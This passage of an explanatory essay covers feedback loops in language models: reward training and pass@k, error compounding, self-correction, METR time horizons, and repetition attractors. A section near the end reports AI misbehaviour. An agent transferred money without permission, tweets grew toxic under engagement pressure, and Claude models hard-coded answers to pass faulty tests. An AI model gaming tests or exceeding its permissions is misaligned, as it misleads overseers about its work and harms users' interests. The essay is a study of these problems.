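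Results on more practical tasks are mixed. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a model with 27 billion weights that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. After reward training, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the supervised version it started from. The reward-trained version solved 33 problems that the supervised version did not, and missed one that the supervised version solved. The gap narrowed between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the reward-trained version had almost no problems left to solve.

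Tuning also seems to give models that search for information new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent had 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searches in each. On one set of questions, reward training added five that the base agent had never solved and lost one that it had. Supervised tuning on the same 200 training problems added three and lost seven. In *KARL* (2026), a tuned search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. However, sixteen attempts can miss problems that the base model sometimes solves. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem would fail all sixteen in 72% of cases.

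Newer evidence also supports the sceptics. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on physics questions in which a familiar formula no longer applies. Reward training helped a great deal overall, but it rarely helped on the kinds of question that the base model never solved. For seven of eight such kinds, none of roughly 8,500 sampled answers earned a reward, and the policy gradient stayed at zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another crossover, in which tuning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

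The two kinds of result are compatible if training includes problems of graded difficulty. Suppose a hard problem needs four shortcuts and the base model finds each one 1% of the time. It finds all four once in 100 million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. An easier problem that needs only one shortcut produces a reward once in 100 attempts. If practice on such problems raises the probability of finding each shortcut to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 66% of the time. Abdulsalam and colleagues' training mixture was 60% easy problems, whereas the physics models had no successes to learn from.

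### What pass@k can decide

Pass@k can show which model solves more problems in a fixed number of attempts, but not that a model is incapable of solving one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that softmax gives every token some probability, so every correct answer has some chance of appearing. Asking whether a model can solve a problem therefore only makes sense for a practical amount of computing. In that sense, the paper's training method produced a model that solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model could.

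Failing every time in a large sample also doesn't prove that a model can't succeed, since the success rate of a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still be as high as about 0.3%. Whether 0.3% counts as an ability depends on how much compute an attempt takes and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. With a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a program, a user can run a base model 64 times and keep the answer that passes. Without one, the user has no way to choose among the 64 answers, so success on the first attempt matters much more than a high pass@64.

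The measure is weakest for tasks with few possible answers. In the parity experiments, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time, so a model that guessed at random would score about as well on pass@10 as one that could compute parity.

### Reliable choices along a chain

Even if tuning only changes how often a model makes choices it already could have made, those changes add up over a long chain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many choices matter. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write answers to 120 AIME problems, but wherever its favourite next token differed from that of its reward-trained version, they used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions:

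| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with about 4% borrowed tokens | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. The base model read each of them as input, so they also changed all the text that followed. Its answers grew from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's. Borrowing only the first word recovered about a third of the gain, since the trained model always began with "Alright" and the base model usually didn't.

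The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting such words by a fixed rule did not give the same benefit as the trained model's later choices. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours whole answers that already have a high probability under the base model. It helped a little on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. If tuning had only sharpened the base model's existing preferences, this method should have done better. However, it approximates those preferences imperfectly, and more of its long answers ended in repetition or without a result.

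About 4% of 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 choices per answer. The cup puzzle shows what better choices could be worth over chains of this size and longer. Suppose a base model writes each new order of the cups correctly 99% of the time and a tuned model 99.9% of the time, with independent errors that neither model corrects:

| Moves | Base model, one attempt | Base model, pass@64 | Tuned model, one attempt |
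|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 99.6% | 78% |
| 2,500 | 1 in 80 billion | Practically 0 | 8% |

With 250 moves, tuning looks like selection because the base model catches up after a few dozen attempts, but with 2,500 moves the same tuned model solves lists that its base model would never solve in practice. The individual step is the same in both rows. A crossover on short problems therefore doesn't rule out a large gain on long ones, and most of the pass@k experiments used problems a model can finish in a few thousand tokens.

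By the theorists' standard, this is not a new ability, because both models have the same architecture and the base model could already carry out every step. If an ability means finishing a task within an affordable number of attempts, the tuned model has gained one, and the gain is so large because of the loop. In a network that answered in one pass, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add only 0.9 percentage points.

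## Whether errors pile up as a model reads its own output

Over 2,500 moves, a tuned model that gets 99.9% of steps right does far better than a base model that gets 99% right, but only if a single mistake ruins the whole run. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same assumption in a 2023 argument against today's language models, which he presented in slides for a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. The trade publication PPC Land reported that he repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, where he said that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed".

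### One chance of error per token

LeCun pictures the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token. Only some of the branches lead to correct answers. Let *e* be the probability that a token leaves those branches. If a model can't get back once it has left, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce *e* but doesn't think it can make *e* zero, so he wants to replace models that generate one token at a time.

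| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Length at which half the answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 tokens |

The last column can also support a more hopeful view. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which a model still succeeds with probability *s* as ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable length ten times greater. Under LeCun's formula, a model can therefore manage any finite length, though not an unlimited one, if its error rate is low enough. To fill a million-token window correctly half the time, it would need to make about 7 errors per 10 million tokens.

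Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every position, that they are independent of each other, that the model never recovers from one, and that every token is equally important.

Most tokens have little effect on whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model and its reward-trained version preferred different tokens at only about 4% of positions. If each of those positions carried a 1% risk of error and the others carried none, a 1,000-token answer would have 40 risky positions and a 67% chance of being correct. That chance would fall more slowly with length than if every token carried the same risk, but it would still fall, because longer answers have more risky positions.

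Errors that cluster make a larger difference. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets about 50% of its 1,000-token answers right, instead of the 0.004% it would get if every token had a 1% chance of error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth.

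### Letting a run recover

Fridman's question concerns the assumption that matters most. A model that can notice and repair mistakes moves back and forth between two states, on track and off track. Suppose that it goes off track with probability *e* at each step and, once off, gets back with probability *c*. Let *p* now stand for the share of time it spends on track in the long run. Departures and returns must balance, so

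*p* · *e* = (1 − *p*) · *c*

and therefore

*p* = *c* / (*c* + *e*)

For *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, this is 91%. On average, the model stays on track for 100 tokens, then takes 10 to get back. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track is 94% after 10 tokens, 91% after 50 and still 91% after 1,000.

LeCun's formula gives the probability that a text contains no mistakes, while the two-state model gives the probability that the run is on track at a given moment, such as when the model writes its final answer. A typical run of 1,000 tokens would contain about nine mistakes. These mistakes may not matter in a chain of thought, because the user needs only the answer. They matter a great deal when the user needs the whole text, as with a legal contract, unless the model can go back and edit it.

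LeCun's tree can accommodate this if a correct answer may include a mistake followed by its correction. A repairable mistake then stays on the correct branches, and *e* counts only the mistakes that the model will never repair. The formula still holds, but *e* is much smaller, and nobody can infer it from the model's ordinary error rate.

In some tasks, a model can recover from a mistake without doing anything to correct it. If it has to remember the last colour mentioned in a story, a mistake disappears as soon as the story mentions another colour. In the cup puzzle, however, a wrong order stays wrong even if the model makes every later swap correctly, because the same swap applied to two different orders always gives two different results. Unless a second mistake happens to cancel the first, the model has to go back to an earlier line and redo the moves, which are still in the prompt.

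The two-state model fails when a mistake can't be undone. An agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, may delete the only copy of a file or send an email to the wrong person. The chance of success then declines exponentially again, at a rate that depends only on how often irreversible mistakes happen. If they happen once in 10,000 steps on average, the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding them over 1,000 steps, 37% over 10,000 and 0.005% over 100,000.

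The model also assumes that *e* and *c* stay constant. If a mistake makes further mistakes more likely, or becomes harder to notice once later steps depend on it, the long-run share falls. With *e* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.02, for example, the run would be on track only 29% of the time.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers worried about errors piling up long before current language models. During next-token training, a model never reads its own mistakes, but in use it does. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It is like teaching someone to drive using only recordings of perfect driving, which never show how to steer back from the edge of the road. According to Sinha and colleagues, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015, because a model that trains on its own text can learn to correct its mistakes.

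To see whether a model's own mistakes affect its later accuracy, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. Each total becomes part of the text the model reads in the next turn.

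The five largest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, this would have taken until turn 69. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when doing only one, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a running total.

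Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately and ignored whether the previous total was right. The growing length of the input might explain this, since models often get worse with longer inputs. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same in every case, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

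The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Larger models handled long histories better. With an error-free history, the largest models tested (over 200 billion weights) were almost perfect at turn 100, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Text with many wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total, so a model trained to predict likely text will tend to write one.

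This is good evidence that the errors are not independent, but the dependence made the model do worse in these runs than LeCun's formula with a constant *e* would have predicted.

### What thinking changes

Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a chain of thought before each answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Ordinary models that were only told to reason step by step still got worse as errors in the history increased.

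Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training with rewards may have led the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or it may help that the software deletes the chains from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. The researchers read the chains and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

A further test supports the second explanation. When the researchers let a non-thinking model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, read only its most recent turns, it too worked correctly for longer. Reading less of its own output is therefore part of the remedy. This works here because the latest total is all the next turn needs from earlier turns, but it would not work in a task that needs an early result again much later.

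The stable scores show that the thinking models didn't make new mistakes more often after earlier ones. We can't tell from the scores whether the models repaired old mistakes, because a correct update counts even if the total was already wrong. In the two-state model, thinking stopped earlier mistakes from raising *e*, but the experiment didn't measure *c*.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested managed more than about six words. The results with thinking were very different:

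| Model (2025) | Words in the longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors occurred at a constant rate and were permanent, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error per 10,000 words of the list. That rate is a hundred times lower than the 1% per token in LeCun's example, even though each word takes several tokens of thinking.

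Adding up a list doesn't require many steps in sequence, since a shallow circuit can do it in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 tables of numbers that the model had to multiply in order. Without a chain, even the largest models failed to multiply two tables, and chains again helped a great deal. On the original task, using the same number of tokens to write many short answers and take a vote helped only a little. Reliability improved mostly because the sequence was longer, even though the extra length gave each run more chances to go wrong.

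### Checking without outside help

A model can recover only if it notices its mistake. Reward training can make checking a habit, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and for Qwen on Countdown, but a check is itself a calculation that can go wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. When it checks its answers, it repairs 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones. Its accuracy is then

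0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%

so checking made it slightly worse. If it keeps checking, its accuracy approaches 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, whatever it was at the start. This is the two-state formula again, with rounds of checking in place of tokens. A model that starts at 50% gains from the same habit, reaching 62.5% after one round. Self-checking can therefore help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

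A model overthinks when it keeps working without any benefit or reasons its way from a right answer to a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues saw this when they told models to recheck their previous total before each new turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. The thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly improved. They overthought, often failed at the check itself, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while recalculating. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better in the early turns, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context window sooner and then failed more abruptly.

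With a reliable outside test, the model can stop revising a program once it passes, so it no longer spoils right answers. With the same 30% chance of repairing a wrong one, five rounds raise accuracy from 90% to about 98%, provided that the tests never pass a faulty program.

Miranda's example of this kind of arrangement is Lean, a program that accepts or rejects the steps of a mathematical proof, so that a model can discard a rejected step and try another. He proposes measuring how success falls with length, and testing whether LeCun's formula or one that includes recovery fits the results better. If the formula with recovery fits better, he argues, the important comparison is between systems with and without a checker, and researchers need not abandon token-by-token generation. He doesn't carry out the test in his post.

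Outside feedback doesn't guarantee recovery, however. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs, collected and annotated by other researchers, of agents working in simulated environments or with tools. They estimate that agents repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants). One agent in WebShop kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough because deciding whether a step was a mistake, and what caused it, is often a matter of judgement.

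### How long current systems stay on task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how models cope with longer tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times experts on most of the tasks, has each model attempt every task six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

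*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in three years. If mistakes were permanent and came at a constant rate per hour of human work, that rate would have had to fall 180-fold between the two models. LeCun's argument allows for such a fall but gives no reason to expect it.

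The exact values are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks and few long ones remained. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

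Two independent analyses found further problems. Much of the human timing rests on few attempts or on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in this timing as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which the horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so improving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

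METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

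*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward to account for unclear or impossible tasks. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster.

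OpenAI's figures also allow a simple test of LeCun's formula. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If mistakes were permanent and came at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate:

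| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Predicted, 4–8 hours | Reported, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Success fell much less with length than the formula predicts. This could mean that the agents recover from many of their mistakes, or that some tasks suit them better than others. OpenAI's figures at least partly support the second explanation, since agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures that depend this much on the task are far from independent, whether or not the model can recover from its mistakes.

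None of these measurements isolates the generation loop. METR's agents can use software tools, which give them outside information such as error messages and failed tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better use of outside information as much as better use of the model's own text. Sinha and colleagues' running totals come closer to isolating the loop, because the model receives only the next word and is never told whether its last total was right.

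## Repetition, cycles and variety in long self-fed runs

A long run can fail even if no single step is wrong, because the model may repeat the same lines until it reaches its length limit. Other runs keep changing but drift towards the same few themes. Researchers describe these patterns using dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly to its own results.

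### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

A dynamical system has a set of states and a rule that turns each state into the next. For a language model, the state is the text in the context window. Each step adds a token and, if the window is full, drops the oldest one.

Take a model with two tokens, A and B, a window of three tokens and greedy decoding. The window can hold eight texts. Suppose the model's favourite next tokens are these:

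| Window | Token added | Next window |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | AAA |
| BAA | A | AAA |
| ABA | B | BAB |
| BAB | A | ABA |
| AAB | A | ABA |
| BBA | B | BAB |
| ABB | A | BBA |
| BBB | A | BBA |

AAA is a fixed point because the rule maps it to itself. ABA and BAB form a cycle of length two, and a model that starts from BBB enters this cycle and writes A, B, A, B forever. The fixed point and the cycle are both attractors, since other windows lead into them and nothing leads out.

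Every run with greedy decoding and a finite window must eventually end in a fixed point or a cycle, but this explains little about real models. Until the window is full, the text gets longer at every step, so no state can occur twice. If a model starts repeating a sentence after a few hundred tokens, it does so because of the probabilities it has learned.

If the model instead draws its tokens at random, picking the most likely one 90% of the time, it can't stay at AAA forever because it will eventually draw a B. Three draws are enough to get from any window to any other, so the run never gets stuck in a loop permanently. It can still stay in one for a long time. If every token in a loop has a probability of 99.99%, the model has about a 90% chance of staying in it for another 1,000 tokens.

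Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of *p*. If *p* is 0.9, any token with a probability above 90% becomes the only candidate, so a loop made of such tokens is as hard to leave as under greedy decoding.

### Rewriting the same sentence

The simplest experiments have a model rewrite a sentence, then rewrite the result, and so on. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (books, film scripts and news) and had four models rephrase them 50 times. Each call contained only the instruction and the latest version of the sentence, not earlier ones.

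With greedy decoding, most runs soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A Llama model alternated between two other versions of the sentence, so the cycle depends on the model as well as the sentence.

Sampling gave much more variety. GPT-4o-mini, at a temperature of 0.7, produced these average numbers of different sentences:

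| Source of the first sentence | In 50 rounds | In 500 rounds | Runs with a new sentence in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24 | 104 | 67% |
| Books | 24 | 106 | 66% |
| News | 31 | 163 | 76% |

In a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, each state is either recurrent or transient. A run is certain to return to any recurrent state it visits, but it eventually leaves a transient state for good. The greedy runs quickly reached a small set of recurrent states. For the sampled runs, 500 rounds are too few to distinguish a long transient phase from a very large recurrent set. Geng and colleagues estimated how often each run should visit its common sentences in the long term, but these estimates predicted visits in the second half of a run no better than simple counts from the first half.

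When sentences were repeatedly translated into another language and back, some runs settled on a version that stopped changing, and others moved among a few similar versions. Google Translate, which nearly always gives the same translation for the same input, produced far fewer versions than GPT-4o-mini with sampling. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, it rarely repeated one exactly, but individual sentences often came back.

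Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found cycles even with sampling. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and measured how closely each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. Their score is

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*_i, *T*_(i−2))

where *T*_i is the text after round *i* and *d* is the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.60. In a related test on paragraphs, a single paraphrase changed about 68% of the text, so versions two rounds apart were much more alike than a text and its direct paraphrase.

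A two-step cycle makes sense for this task because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model can satisfy the instruction by returning to A. When Wang and colleagues required each version to differ from the previous two, the cycle grew to three steps. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth. Switching between prompts or between models did not break the cycle. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each round weakened it from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing words with synonyms hardly weakened it.

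The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues counted exact repetitions, so a sentence with one changed word counted as new. Wang and colleagues measured similarity instead. They also generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. The cycles were weaker when they picked a candidate at random.

A run that ends up somewhere familiar is good evidence of an attractor only if we know how much runs differ by chance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured this mainly with GPT-4o-mini, which continued its own text for 30 steps. The resulting texts were then grouped by similarity. Two runs that differed only in their random draws ended in different groups about 35% of the time. Inserting about 40 tokens halfway through raised this to 50%, so most of the apparent effect of the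 insertion was chance.

The amount of earlier text the model could read also mattered. After an insertion of 400 tokens, about 36% of runs left their group and were still outside it at the end when the model could read only the latest 12,000 characters, compared with about 50% when it could read the full history. Some runs that seem to return to an attractor may therefore return because the model can no longer read the inserted text.

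### Repetition in reasoning models

Repetition is an old problem for language models. In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues named it "neural text degeneration" and showed that decoding methods that favour the most probable text tend to produce dull, repetitive output. Wolfram later saw the same thing with GPT-2. The problem became less severe as models grew and their tuning data improved, but Pipis, Garg and colleagues reported in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) that it came back with reasoning models.

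One study gave AIME problems to open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and drew 20 answers per problem at each of several temperatures. It counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning chains it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

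Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause, since a perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more than QwQ-32B does. They explain how this can happen with a small model of learning. Suppose that in the training text, the writer takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The right step is one of five, depending on the problem, and the student can't tell which. The student's best guess is then to spread the 70% evenly:

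- each of the five steps: 0.70 / 5 = 14%
- restating the fact: 30%

Greedy decoding always picks the restatement, which changes nothing, so it picks it again next time. Sampling gets the model out of the loop, but the model needs about seven tries on average to find the right step, while a perfect learner would need fewer than two. The real models likewise mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but the smaller ones still wrote longer chains than QwQ-32B, which is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

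OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on one problem, restating how to form a two-letter word. QwQ-32B, also using greedy decoding, made progress when it continued from just before the final loop. On another problem, the smaller model repeatedly made the same mistake, detected the contradiction and started again. Detecting the contradiction didn't help because the model kept returning to the state that had produced the mistake.

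Once a loop begins, it tends to strengthen itself, since the model becomes more confident in the next repetition as it reads more of them. Suppose the chance of leaving is 10% after the first repetition and halves every time after that. The chance of never leaving is then

(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025) … ≈ 81%

even though the model could leave at every step. A finite window limits this effect, because once the repetitions fill it, the chance of leaving stops falling.

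### Models that talk to each other

When two models talk, each reads the other's output, so the pair forms one larger loop. In 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, kept ending up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interviewee who had read all the transcripts describes the same sequence and was startled by how consistent it was.

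Scott Alexander argues that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's friendly tone. If a tendency grows by 10% per turn, it is nearly seven times as strong after 20 turns. This explanation fits the transcripts, but Ko and Geiping consider the phenomenon poorly understood. It also depended on the set-up. When Claude could end conversations with itself, it did so at turn 7 on average, according to the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's 2025 report on testing the models. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists less spiritual behaviour in that model than in earlier ones, though the comparison comes from an automated audit, not free conversations.

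Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have such end points. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, arguing opposite sides. They turned each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected style and behaviour more than subject matter. When both debaters were copies of the same model, different models' conversations started close together, but each model's drifted to its own region of the vector space. This also happened when the debaters weren't given opposing roles.

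In mixed pairs, the models moved towards each other's regions, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which began to comment on the debate itself, as Claude Haiku did. GPT-4.1 nano easily lost its usual style. The regions are quite broad, and Ko and Geiping use "attractor" by analogy, since 20 turns can't show that a conversation would stay in one region forever.

### When output returns through the world

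A model's output can also change the situation the model responds to next. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The term usually refers to training, but in this study the weights stayed fixed and the problem arose while the model was in use.

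In one experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model had to write Twitter posts that would get more engagement. It could read and improve on its earlier posts, and over several rounds the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. They call this output refinement. In policy refinement, the model changes its plan after meeting an obstacle. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill finds too little money in the account and transfers some from another account without permission. Both experiments used simulations, but they show why a test of a single reply can miss such behaviour, since the first post or the first attempt to pay may be harmless.

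The system card for Claude 4 describes a related evaluation that gave models programming tasks with a planted fault, such as an incorrect test, that made an honest solution impossible. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct program, saw one test fail, then added a line that returned the number the faulty test expected. Once the test passes, nothing prompts the model to change the program again, so the program with the added line is a fixed point of the loop.

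| Model | Tricks without a warning | Tricks with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |

The warning told the model not to write code for particular tests and to say so if the task was unreasonable. It worked well for the two newer models, so feedback from the world doesn't force a model into writing code like that. The experiment had no version without feedback, so we can't tell how much the loop contributed and how much the models had learned in training.

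### Temperature and tuning

Raising the temperature reliably makes exact repetition rarer, but it doesn't always produce useful variety. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, successive paraphrases differed more but still followed a two-step cycle, and at higher settings the text became nonsense.

The effect of tuning is harder to establish, because none of the rewriting or conversation experiments compared a tuned model with its base version. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several models tuned to follow instructions. Tuning on long chains of thought may bring loops back, since these chains contain a lot of backtracking and rechecking, which return a model to earlier points in its reasoning.

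Variety within a run differs from variety between runs. A tuned model may write fluent text without repeating itself and still produce much the same solution in every run. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 drop after reward training, which would fit this, although pass@256 measures solved problems, not the variety of the text.

### Why variety doesn't measure computing power

Irrgang tried to isolate the effect of the feedback loop by removing it from small transformers that combined two languages and wrote one character at a time. In one condition, the model read its own characters back as usual. In the other, it had the same weights and random seeds, but its characters never entered its input. With the loop, the text drifted away from its starting point and switched between regimes, or styles of output, a median of three times, compared with zero without the loop.

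Part of this result is built into the design. If the input never changes, the probabilities can't change either, so the text can't drift. The study also has a single author and used very small models. The content of the returned characters hardly mattered as long as they varied, which is the more interesting finding. In the cup puzzle, by contrast, He and colleagues' models could only guess when random tokens replaced their chains. Random input can therefore keep a text changing without helping the model calculate.

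Even a very simple computation can produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. Repeatedly applying the formula *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) is enough. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found chaos in a modified loop that fed a model the probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Jones stresses that ordinary sampled generation with a growing text is a different system.

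A model can compute a great deal without randomness. Schuurmans and colleagues set the temperature to zero when they used Gemini to run a universal computer, because a single unexpected token would have spoiled the calculation. A correct chain can look like the output of a model stuck in a loop. If someone swaps the same two of five cups 50 times, a correct chain listing the order after each swap alternates between two orders, so a more varied chain would be wrong.

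## Feeding back hidden states instead of words

A model that writes out its steps has to turn each result into a token before its lower layers can use that result. Some researchers think this throws away most of what the network has just computed, so they have built models that feed back hidden vectors instead. They call this latent reasoning, and people discussing AI safety online often call it "neuralese".

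### What a token leaves out

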